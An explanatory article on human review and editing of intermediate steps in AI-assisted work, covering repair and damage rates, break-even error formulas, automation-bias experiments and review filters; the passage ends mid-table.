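# Human review and editing of intermediate steps in AI-assisted work, and whether the edits add errors

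## What people review, and what they can do with it

Many AI systems show a person part of their work before it is complete. Hospital prescribing software displays a warning, a writing assistant offers a draft, and a travel program lists the bookings it is about to make. The person decides what happens next, and any change they make may remove an error or add one.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave a simulated assistant a request to book a flight from London to Amsterdam for the next morning and a return flight for that night. The assistant drafted a plan with four main steps: search for an outbound flight, book it, search for a return flight, and book that. Each step listed its details. The first search, for example, had London as the departure city, the next day as the date and morning as the time slot. Before anything is bought, a user can run the plan as it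 is, discard it, or change one line, such as morning to afternoon, and then run it.

An *intermediate step* is an output that a system shows before the final result and that later steps or a final decision depend on. The plan is an intermediate step, and so is each line of it, since the user can change each line separately. The user can *accept* a step by leaving it unchanged, *override* it by rejecting it or replacing it entirely, or *edit* it by changing part of it and letting the work continue.

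The line between overriding and editing is not always clear in real interfaces. Once the flight plan is running, the assistant that He and colleagues built shows each action before carrying it out, with three buttons beneath. "Proceed" accepts the action. "Specify Action" lets the user override it by picking another action from a list and filling in the details by hand. "Feedback" falls between an override and an edit, because the user types what is wrong and the assistant proposes a new action.

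### Why an edit is different from a new answer

Suppose the assistant had returned only a ticket for an 8 a.m. flight, and the user had swapped it for one at 2 p.m. She would have overridden a final answer, and she would know what she was getting because she picked it.

Changing "morning" to "afternoon" in the plan works differently. The search returns a different list of flights, the assistant selects one, and the booking step buys it. The user may never see the list. The return search, further down the plan, is still for an evening flight. If the new outbound flight lands at five, she may have only an hour or two in Amsterdam, and no step in the plan checks for that.

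Edits to the structure of a plan can have effects that are even harder to foresee. In this system, the software turns each main step into exactly one action, so a user who merges a search step with a booking step may lose one of the two actions. The assistant's own plans sometimes had the same fault. For a currency task, it put buying euros and selling dollars in a single main step, and the automatic run only bought the euros. Users could fix this with a "split" button that divides one step into two, but they would have to know the one-action rule to see why the plan needed it.

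When a person accepts a wrong step, later steps build on the error. In a task about a trip to Japan, the assistant picked the wrong one of several routes and then booked hotels to match it. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, describe a fatal case from aviation. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757, descending towards Cali in Colombia, typed in part of the code for a navigation beacon near the city. The flight computer listed the beacons that matched, and the crew took the first one, which was behind them at Bogotá. The computer began to turn the aircraft around, and the aircraft hit a mountain shortly afterwards.

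### Five kinds of step

Intermediate steps vary a good deal in what they ask of the reviewer. The table sorts them into five kinds.

| Kind of step | Example | Accept | Override | Edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | A warning that a new prescription may interact with a drug the patient already takes | Change the prescription | Dismiss the warning and prescribe anyway | Rarely possible |
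| Agent's action | A request to run a command on the user's computer | Approve it | Refuse it | Alter the command, then let it run |
| Plan | The four steps for booking a flight | Let the plan run | Discard it | Change, add or delete a line |
| Value or score | A forecast of next week's sales in a shop | Order stock to match | Order a different amount | Correct one figure behind the forecast and let the model recompute |
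| Draft | A reply to a patient's message | Send it as it stands | Delete it and write another | Rewrite a sentence |

An alert is usually the machine's response to something a person has just done, whereas the other four kinds are pieces of the machine's work that a person checks. Accepting an alert means changing one's own decision. People also tend to receive many alerts and can become less attentive to them, which researchers call alert fatigue.

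People can review a value or score at the end of the work or at an intermediate step. A judge who sees a defendant's risk score and decides against it has overridden a final recommendation. A doctor might use a model that first estimates several features of an X-ray and then computes a diagnosis from them. If she corrects one feature, the model recomputes the diagnosis. She has made an edit in the full sense and, like the traveller who changed one word, doesn't directly control the result.

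In the table, actions and plans belong to AI agents. An *AI agent* is a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It combines a large language model, which has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text, with software that connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment service. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that agents usually follow when they operate a computer. The program takes a screenshot, the model generates the next action from the screenshot and the user's instructions, and the program clicks or types accordingly before taking another screenshot. On a hotel site, one pass might fill in the city and the next the dates. A long task takes dozens of passes, and a mistake in an early one can spoil everything after it. Users who check only at the end may therefore have to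 start again, but approving every click would save them little work over doing the task by hand.

### Relying too much and too little

*Over-reliance* means accepting what is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting what is right. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Losses like the mills' are easy to overlook because no single event marks them.

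Reducing one of these failures also tends to increase the other. A manager who tells staff to distrust the AI can expect them to accept fewer wrong steps but reject more right ones. Almost any policy would seem successful to someone who looked at only one of the two failures.

Whether someone relies on an aid "too much" depends on whether we judge their overall policy or each decision. Dzindolet and colleagues start from a rational decision maker, who relies on an aid whenever doing so brings the best results overall. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant gets 95 flight plans in 100 right, and that a user who reworked every plan by hand would end up with 90 right. Accepting every plan is then the better policy, so it is not over-reliance by that standard, although someone judging each plan separately would count five cases of over-reliance.

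For their own measurements Dzindolet and colleagues count case by case, using two conditional probabilities:

- over-reliance: P(the person is wrong, given that the aid is wrong)
- under-reliance: P(the person is wrong, given that the aid is right)

This way of counting suits experiments, where the experimenter knows the right answer to every case. It shows only that trusting the aid went badly on that occasion, not that the person was foolish to trust it.

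Both definitions fit a choice between two answers better than they fit editing. A user may correctly see that a line in a plan is wrong but replace it with another wrong line. She has not relied on the machine, yet the plan is no better. She may also fix the line but break a later one that was correct. An account of editing therefore has to cover both the decision to make a change and what happens to the work afterward.

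### From Fitts's list to editable plans

Engineers and psychologists argued about whether people should check machines or the reverse long before AI agents existed. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a report by ten psychologists for an American government board, contains a list that the field still cites. The psychologists thought people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. They thought machines were better at responding quickly and with force, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, computation and other deductive reasoning, and doing many things at once.

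The group cautioned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, calls the list well out of date, because sensors and computers have overtaken people on many of the items that Fitts credited to them. Anyone who defends human review today by citing a fixed human strength, such as pattern recognition, has to show that people still do it better than machines.

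A less famous part of the report bears more directly on review. Fitts and his colleagues considered an arrangement in which automatic equipment controls the traffic and a person watches, ready to take over if it fails. They thought poorly of it because people with long stretches of nothing to do become bored and inattentive, and a monitor who has not been following the traffic cannot make a sensible decision in an emergency. They suggested having machines check people instead. For example, equipment might make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected some readers to dispute this and wanted research to settle it.

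In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, two specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), named three problems with automation. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation, which they commonly traced to false alarms. Designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is, so most of its warnings are false. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. A reviewer's job can come about this way, created because the machine was not quite good enough to work alone rather than designed around what people do well.

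Their term *use* meant switching automation on or off. This definition suits an autopilot, but it suits a flight plan with an editable time slot much less well, because the user can leave the automation on and change the information it works from.

Recent agent interfaces let people review and edit intermediate steps. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft for studying how people and agents work together. A lead agent writes a plan in ordinary sentences and names the component that will carry out each step, such as a web browser or a code writer. The user can edit the plan directly, ask for changes in a message, or have the system write a new one, and execution starts only when the user accepts the plan. After that, the user can pause the agent and take over its browser. The system always requests permission before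 uploading a file and never before scrolling. For button clicks, which may or may not be reversible, a second language model judges whether to request permission.

Mozannar and colleagues give several reasons why editing a plan should help. One is that users have information the agent lacks. For example, an agent asked to buy a charger for a Surface laptop might reasonably plan to search Amazon, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it can change that step before the search begins. Another reason is that clearing up a misunderstanding takes less effort at the start than after an hour of work.

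Cocoa, a tool that Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built for scientific researchers, places the plan inside a document editor. The researcher assigns each step to the agent or to herself, and can run the steps one at a time or all together. She can edit the agent's results as well as its instructions. If a search turns up poor papers, she can delete them and add others, and later steps use the corrected list. When an edit changes the direction of the plan, Cocoa offers to rewrite the steps that follow. In the paper's example, a researcher changes a step to search for authors instead of papers, so the next step, finding common themes in the papers, has nothing to work on. Cocoa proposes replacement steps and asks before inserting them. This partly addresses the problem of unseen consequences, but it also gives the user new steps to review that she did not write.

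### Two expectations

The usual argument for such interfaces is that a person who can edit will catch the machine's errors. Before their experiment, He and colleagues hypothesized that involving users in planning would improve the result, and that involving them in execution would too. They reasoned that editing a plan resembles debugging a program and should make people think critically. Employers appear to reason similarly. According to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Amazon has reportedly said that its junior and mid-level software engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. The columnist doubts that giving a human the final say will reliably combine the strengths of people and AI, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking the evidence.

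The opposite expectation is that a person's edits will add errors to good work. Fitts's group gave it early support, holding that machines could generally carry out specific functions with fewer errors than people. The flight request shows how easily this could happen. The full request mentions an important meeting next Wednesday and then asks for flights tomorrow. A conscientious reviewer might notice the mismatch and change the date to Wednesday. By the standard of He and colleagues, who count the original plan as correct, that edit would be an error, although a good human travel agent would probably have called the customer to ask.

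Both expectations can hold for the same person at once, because the first concerns steps that were wrong before she reviewed them and the second concerns steps that were right. Which matters more depends on how many of each she sees.

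## How to count the errors that editing removes and adds

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 steps and 200 of them are wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the wrong ones and introduces errors into 5% of the 800 right ones. She removes 100 errors and adds 40, so 140 remain. If only 50 steps had been wrong, at the same rates she would have removed 25 errors and added about 48, increasing the total from 50 to about 73.

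Three rates are enough to describe the errors that editing removes and adds. The *starting error rate*, p, is the share of steps that are wrong before review. The *repair rate*, r, is the share of wrong steps that review corrects. The *damage rate*, d, is the share of right steps that review makes wrong.

A step that is wrong after review was either wrong already and not fixed, which has probability p(1 − r), or right until the reviewer broke it, which has probability (1 − p)d. Adding the two gives

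error rate after review = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)d

Review helps if this is less than p, which happens when the repairs, pr, outnumber the damage, (1 − p)d. Solving for p gives

p > d / (r + d)

The right-hand side is the *break-even rate*. For the reviewer above, with r = 0.5 and d = 0.05, it is 0.05/0.55, or about 9.1%.

| Errors before review | Removed | Added | Errors after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
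| 20% | 10% | 4% | 14% |
| 9.1% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 4.75% | 7.25% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.95% | 5.45% |

So the same reviewer can help a weak system and harm a strong one. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same accounting for AI models that revise answers, and shows how quickly the required repair rate rises with initial accuracy. If 75% of answers are right at the start, the repair rate must be more than 3 times the damage rate for revision to help. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times the damage rate, so a reviewer who spoils more than one in 19 right answers lowers overall accuracy even if she fixes every wrong one.

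Reitich also gave two language models each other's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. Llama 3.2 alone got 83.8% right. After seeing Mistral's solutions, it fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%. Mistral alone got 34.6% right. After seeing Llama's solutions, it fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose to 85.2%. The break-even rates are about 41% for Llama and 7% for Mistral. Both r and d changed along with the starting accuracy, so this isn't a clean comparison of one reviewer with two systems.

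### Repair and damage rates can change

The table assumes that r and d stay the same as the system improves. They may not.

One reason is that a better system may leave errors that are harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compares three language models that tried to correct their own answers. The most accurate, at 94%, fixed 16.7% of its errors, while the other two fixed 26.8% and 29.1%. This is weak evidence about human reviewers, but the same pattern is plausible for them. If our reviewer's repair rate fell from 50% to 25% and her damage rate stayed at 5%, her break-even rate would rise from 9.1% to 16.7%.

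People may also check less when they expect fewer errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost to errors that get through. In the paper's example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to repair, and wastes 600 minutes if missed. The reviewer then does best to stop checking once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are still wrong. If more than 0.85% are wrong before review, she lets through about 0.85% however good the system is. Her repair rate is therefore about 92% when 10% of drafts start out wrong, but only 58% when 2% do.

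Lijo's model assumes that repairs never introduce new errors. In practice, a reviewer who checks less also has fewer chances to add errors, so d could fall along with r. I would not assume that the break-even rate changes much.

Misplaced trust can make a reviewer miss errors. When Lijo told an AI reviewer that a drafter erred one-tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

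How often a reviewer adds errors also depends on what information the reviewer has. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, had a model correct its own transcripts of speech. Working from the text alone, it introduced errors into 13–32% of the transcripts that had none, depending on the collection. In one medical dictation, it changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". When it also had the recording, it introduced errors into only 1–3% of the error-free transcripts. The instructions differed between the two conditions, so the recording may not account for the whole gap.

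*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits the repair rate and the damage rate into two parts each. A reviewer repairs a step by noticing an error and then fixing it, and damages one by suspecting a correct step and then making it worse. If she notices 80% of errors and fixes 62.5% of those, her repair rate is 50%. If she also suspects 10% of correct steps and damages half of them, her damage rate is 5%. Telling her to be more suspicious would probably raise both rates. Giving her a reliable source to check against should help her fix more of the wrong steps she flags and damage fewer of the correct ones.

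### Errors of different cost

The counts so far treat every error the same, but translation researchers often weight errors by severity. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, gave a minor error 1 point, a major one 5 and a critical one 25. On that scale, an editor who removes one critical error and adds five minor ones improves the text by 20 points, even though it then contains four more errors.

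To allow for this, the formula needs one more number, k, which is the harm done by a typical added error divided by the harm done by a typical removed one. The break-even rate becomes kd / (r + kd). In the 5% row of the table, review would still do more good than harm if a typical added error did less than about 53% as much harm as a typical removed one. The added errors could just as easily be the more harmful ones. A reviewer who polishes wording but occasionally introduces a wrong dose could do net harm even at a starting error rate of 20%.

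The reviewer's time also counts. Lijo suggests reporting how large the loss from an error must be to change the decision. If a way of working saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes (18/0.03) to correct.

### Ten steps in a row

Small differences in per-step accuracy become large over a whole plan. If all ten steps of a plan must be right and errors are independent, the chance that the plan is right is the per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power. At 95% per step, this is about 60%. If our reviewer goes through every step and lowers accuracy to 92.75%, the chance falls to about 47%. With the weaker system, she raises per-step accuracy from 80% to 86%, and the share of fully correct plans rises from 11% to 22%.

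Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, show a similar effect in a program that checks completed Sudoku boards. A board is valid only if it meets 27 conditions. When the researchers reduced the image resolution, the program's accuracy on each condition fell by only a few percentage points, but the share of boards on which it misjudged at least one condition rose from a quarter to more than half.

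Real errors are rarely independent. An agent that picks the wrong route through Japan will also book the wrong hotels, so some plans contain several errors and others have none. If each step is 95% accurate, the share of fully correct ten-step plans could be as high as 95%, if all the errors fell in the same plans, or as low as 50%, if no plan had more than one. A reviewer's mistakes can cluster in the same way, because someone who misreads the request may change several correct steps to match her misreading.

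The rates can also differ between kinds of task. Reitich measured r and d separately for two successive AI revisions and combined them to predict the final accuracy. When one set of rates was used for every kind of problem, the prediction was about 11 percentage points too high for the most complex arithmetic. Using separate rates for each kind reduced that error to about 6 points. Anyone who wants to know how a long plan turns out should therefore measure the finished result as well as the steps.

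### Why override rates and edit distance are not enough

Organisations usually record what reviewers did, but not whether they were right. Suppose ten of 100 recommendations are wrong, and two doctors each override ten of the 100, an *override rate* of 10%. The first doctor overrides the ten wrong ones and corrects them all, so no errors remain. The second overrides ten good ones and gets each of them wrong, which leaves the ten original errors and adds ten more.

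Two measures common in experiments have the same problem. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of final decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the user moves to the system's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review by Raees and Papangelis (2026), excluded studies that recorded only such measures, because following advice is appropriate only if the advice is correct.

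*Knowing About Knowing* also uses two measures that take correctness into account. The first is how often a user who starts out wrong switches to the system's answer when it is right. The second is how often a user who starts out right keeps her answer when the system is wrong. Both measures require the user to answer before seeing the system's answer, which someone editing a draft never does.

A reviewer's approval is weak evidence of a draft's quality. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) applies an automated error checker to 1,570 drafted replies to patients. The checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded. But a few subtle faults, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts clinicians used.

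*Edit distance*, the amount of text an editor changes, has a different weakness because it counts repairs, damage and harmless rewording alike. Minder and colleagues compared two groups who edited machine translations of scientific abstracts from English into French. One group were experts in language technology, the subject of the abstracts. The team encouraged them to work on their own papers. The other group was mostly translators and linguists. Graders then classified the passages in 24 translations that both groups had edited.

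| What happened to the passage | Subject experts | Translators and linguists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong, then corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Wrong, changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Wrong, left alone | 68 | 131 |
| Right, changed to another right version | 99 | 49 |
| Right, then made wrong | 33 | 26 |

These counts give a repair rate of about 72% for the experts and 54% for the translators. The experts also introduced errors into more correct passages, but their net reduction in errors was still much larger. Nearly a quarter of the experts' edits replaced one acceptable wording with another, which increases edit distance without changing the error count. The damage rate is unknown for both groups because the graders didn't count the correct passages that nobody edited.

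### How to measure repair and damage

The most direct method is for experts to grade each item before and after review, using the same standard and preferably without knowing which version is which. Each item then falls into one of four groups: fixed, still wrong, broken or still right. The number of items in each group gives p, r and d.

Total scores before and after editing don't show how many errors the editing removed and how many it added. Reitich reanalyses a published test in which GPT-4 revised its own answers to 200 problems and went from 191 right to 183. GPT-4 may have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and made eight right ones wrong, or corrected all nine and made 17 right ones wrong.

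Even paired grading can miss an edit that replaces one error with another. Kudryavtsev and colleagues' model changed a misspelling of "oxiconazole", an antifungal, to "oxycontin", an opioid. Both versions are wrong, so paired grading counts the change as neither repair nor damage, although the second error is surely more dangerous.

*Seeded errors* are mistakes that researchers plant in the work so they know what there is to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI reviewers on them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Seven errors got past every system, and Litvak had made all seven by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. He didn't measure false alarms, so a system that flagged every sentence could have scored well.

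*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) estimates false alarms by counting complaints about a copy of each paper with no planted errors. It also includes three copies of each paper with four planted errors each. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and an error that is caught still has to be corrected.

Random assignment is the best way to measure how review affects a finished result. Researchers randomly choose which plans run unedited and which go to reviewers. This captures the later consequences of an edit and prevents reviewers from making themselves look good by choosing easy cases. It measures the net effect of review, but not r and d separately.

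For systems whose intermediate features people can correct, Skirzyński and colleagues define that net effect as an accuracy gain:

gain = P[h(t(g(x), x)) = y] − P[h(g(x)) = y]

Here x is the input, such as an image, and g(x) is the set of features the system detects in it. The function t applies the person's corrections, h computes an answer from the features, and y is the right answer. The gain is the accuracy with corrections minus the accuracy without them. If p, r and d refer to final answers, the gain equals pr − (1 − p)d.

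A reviewer's accuracy is a poor guide to how much their corrections help. In one test, a simulated expert and a language model each judged about 80% of the features correctly. The expert's corrections brought 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, but the language model's brought only 11%, because its mistakes were concentrated on the feature that most often needed correcting.

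In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) used several of these methods to study professional translators. They planted 13 critical errors in machine translations and randomly assigned 24 translators, balanced for speed, to edit with or without highlights on suspect words. Other translators graded a sample of the original and edited texts. With highlights, those working into Italian edited more than twice as much, while those working into Dutch edited about a third less. Overall quality differed modestly, though translators with highlights edited 16–20% more of the planted errors. Measuring only edit distance would have suggested that highlights had opposite effects in the two languages.

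### Choosing which steps to review

A reviewer who adds more errors than she removes when she checks every step may still reduce errors if a filter selects the steps she sees. Suppose that, in the earlier system with a 5% error rate, a filter sends her 80% of the wrong steps and 20% of the right ones. With r = 0.5 and d = 0.05 as before, the error rate falls to 3.95%, whereas it rises to 7.25% if she checks everything. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) shows that, for review to reduce errors, the filter must send her wrong steps at more than (1 − p)d / (pr) times the rate at which it sends her right ones. In this example the threshold is 1.9, and the filter's ratio is 4.

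Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, study how to build such a filter when an editor has time to review only some of a system's responses. They measure two kinds of failure. A *false alarm* is a response that the editor reviews and confirms without changing, counted as a share of all reviewed responses. A *miss* is a response that the filter skips but the editor would have changed, counted as a share of all skipped responses. For the filter above, 83% of reviewed steps would be false alarms and 1.3% of skipped steps would be misses. The false-alarm share is high mostly because errors are rare.

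Mirrokni and colleagues prove that the best policy is to review a response when the probability of an edit exceeds a threshold, which is higher for responses that take longer to check. Their practical version learns from earlier edits and becomes more selective when the editor confirms too many responses. They tested it on four sets of questions, with responses arriving in batches of ten and at most five from each batch going to the editor. It ended with the lowest miss rate on all four sets, lower than that of a language model that picked the cases directly. The "edits" came from the questions' answer keys, not from people at work, although a human annotator checked 200 cases and agreed with 96.5% of those labels.

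The method treats the editor's answer as correct, so it can't measure a damage rate. If the editor makes mistakes, a change that spoils a good response counts as a successful find, and a wrong response that she approves counts as a false alarm. Misses also go uncounted in everyday use, because nobody checks the responses that the filter skips. To estimate them, an organisation has to send a random sample of skipped responses to review.

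## Why people accept wrong advice

A reviewer may miss an error because she doesn't know enough to recognize it. She may also show *automation bias*, following the machine's output even though evidence against it is available to her.

Acting on wrong advice is a *commission error*, and failing to act because the system gave no warning is an *omission error*. A pilot makes an omission error if the altimeter shows the aircraft drifting off its planned altitude and he does nothing because no alert has sounded. Editing does little to prevent omission errors, since there is nothing on the screen to edit. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. One of these studies found that people had more trouble noticing targets that an AI had missed than noticing its false alarms.

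### Early experiments

In 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested pilots in a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. As Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx recount in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), 75% of the pilots shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% with a traditional checklist.

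Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick later asked whether people make such errors because they think computers make better decisions. In an early experiment where all the data were easy to get, that belief strongly predicted whether someone followed computer advice that contradicted the data. In a study from 2000, the link was fairly weak. The three researchers argued that when information takes work to find, vigilance and effort matter more than beliefs about computers.

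In 2012 Goddard and colleagues reviewed the research on clinical decision aids. According to Romeo and Conti's summary, Goddard's team thought that a general disposition to trust contributed most to automation bias. Heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure made the bias worse, while experience and confidence in one's own decision offered some protection.

Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong advice. In a 2023 experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested scores. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. In a 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

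### Expecting the system to be right

People often expect a machine to be right before they have used it. In a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants predicted that an automated aid would do much better than a human aid. The researchers told participants that the automated aid had made twice as many errors as the participants themselves, but explaining why it might err still increased their trust in it, according to Jovchevski and colleagues.

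Experience with a system can strengthen the expectation. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti cover, Nourani and colleagues varied whether people saw a system's strengths or weaknesses first. People who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors than those who saw the weaknesses first, who underestimated what it could do. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports a similar effect over time from his own research. People relied increasingly on systems that gave direct answers, and later missed even obvious errors.

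Expecting a system to be right because it usually has been is often sensible. The reviewer in Lijo's model, who stops checking once errors are rare enough, also acts on such an expectation. It becomes a bias when someone applies it to a case where she has good reason to doubt the system. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a loan officer who judges an applicant with an irregular income to be creditworthy, while an AI labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system was trained on data with too few gig workers, but he defers to it because it has usually been right.

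Jovchevski and colleagues call this *strong* automation bias because the officer has looked at the contrary evidence. They would call it *weak* if he had not looked. The two need different remedies, because making the evidence easier to see helps only people who have not seen it.

The clearest evidence that people defer to AI advice even after examining the material themselves comes from a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the expert dropped their own assessment in favour of a conflicting AI recommendation. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong.

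These experts may have been unsure of themselves and reasonably preferred a system with a good record. That explanation remains possible because 29 against 38 is close, and deferring would have been the right policy with a slightly better AI. An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) is harder to explain this way. In a game about whether to cooperate with a partner, some participants had judged from the partner's record that he was very likely to refuse. Of these participants, 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

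### Attention, effort and responsibility

Divided attention seems to worsen automation bias more than it causes it. Human-factors researchers first used it to explain the bias, reasoning that a pilot doing several jobs at once does not monitor the automated one. In 2017, Lyell and Coiera reviewed studies in which people had only one task, such as reading an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), and found the bias there too. Time pressure did not make the pathologists in Rosbach's study more likely to follow wrong advice, but it made their errors larger when they did. Attention can also decline with repetition, which is a particular problem when AI agents keep asking for approval.

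The effort of checking explains more of the evidence. Lyell and Coiera concluded that the harder an output is to verify, the more likely people are to trust it too much. Jovchevski and colleagues report an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with a simulated program. In the simpler scenarios, wrong decision support increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no support. Students made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice.

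Kupfer and colleagues (2023) found similar results in a hiring experiment with 93 participants. Romeo and Conti report that participants who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Participants checked less when the dashboard reduced each candidate to a single matching score, though this did not measurably harm their decisions.

Even if people accept wrong advice mainly because checking it is hard, explaining the AI's answer often doesn't help. In one of the reviewed studies, 92 radiologists saw heatmaps marking the parts of a mammogram that led to the AI's suggestion. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the suggestion was right but tended to encourage over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists focused on the marked areas and neglected the rest. An explanation seems to reduce over-reliance only when using it takes less effort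 than doing the task unaided.

Diffuse responsibility is the least well supported of the proposed causes. The idea is that people check less when they share a decision with a machine because nobody feels fully answerable for it. If so, reminding them that they are responsible should make them check more. Kupfer's team found that such reminders had no significant effect, but that telling participants the AI could make errors did increase checking. Lyell and Coiera had also judged accountability ineffective on its own.

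People may accept wrong advice from a machine they don't trust when their institution gives them reasons to follow it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them because doing so lowered the professional risk of a decision. The paper does not count this as automation bias, since the judges were protecting themselves and were not misled.

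### A heart-sound classifier that stopped working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a system that people have reason to trust breaks down. They asked 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced physicians) to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants in the instructions that the AI was 96% accurate.

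The researchers had edited the AI's answers by hand. The edited answers were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the on-screen image of the sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first block, so to score 81%, participants must have rejected between about a tenth and a fifth of its right answers, depending on how many of its wrong ones they caught. In the last block, every AI answer was wrong and each question had only two possible answers, so participants corrected 58% of the errors and accepted 42%.

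Half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of these first judgments did not decline significantly over the four blocks. From the second block on, accuracy with the AI was below this unaided level, so participants could have done better alone.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes. Yet they could have noticed the decline from how often they disagreed with the AI. A physician who is right about 80% of the recordings, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with it on two or three recordings in the first block and on eight in the last.

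Rising disagreement between a physician and an AI can mean that either one is making more errors. The participants seem to have blamed themselves. Among those who judged first, confidence in their own initial answers fell sooner than trust in the AI, even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made people question their own judgment.

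The experiment was a hard test in one respect, because its procedure has no step at which participants learn the right answer. Someone who hears a murmur when a system with 96% accuracy reports "normal" can check that result only against what she hears. In a hospital, she would usually have more evidence, such as the patient's symptoms and other tests. But she would also face fatigue and interruptions, and the system might have performed well for months, all of which could make a failure harder to catch.

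Everyone saw the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the decline. The mismatched images make it impossible to tell how much of the last block's result came from the wrong advice alone. Real malfunctions are also rarely this abrupt. A system that slips from 96% to 90%, or fails only for one group of patients, would produce far fewer disagreements to notice.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

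*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments on wrong AI advice in which 223 physicians received immediate feedback on their decisions. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient recovered. The drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups, so the labels were uninformative.

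| | Drug works | Drug does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
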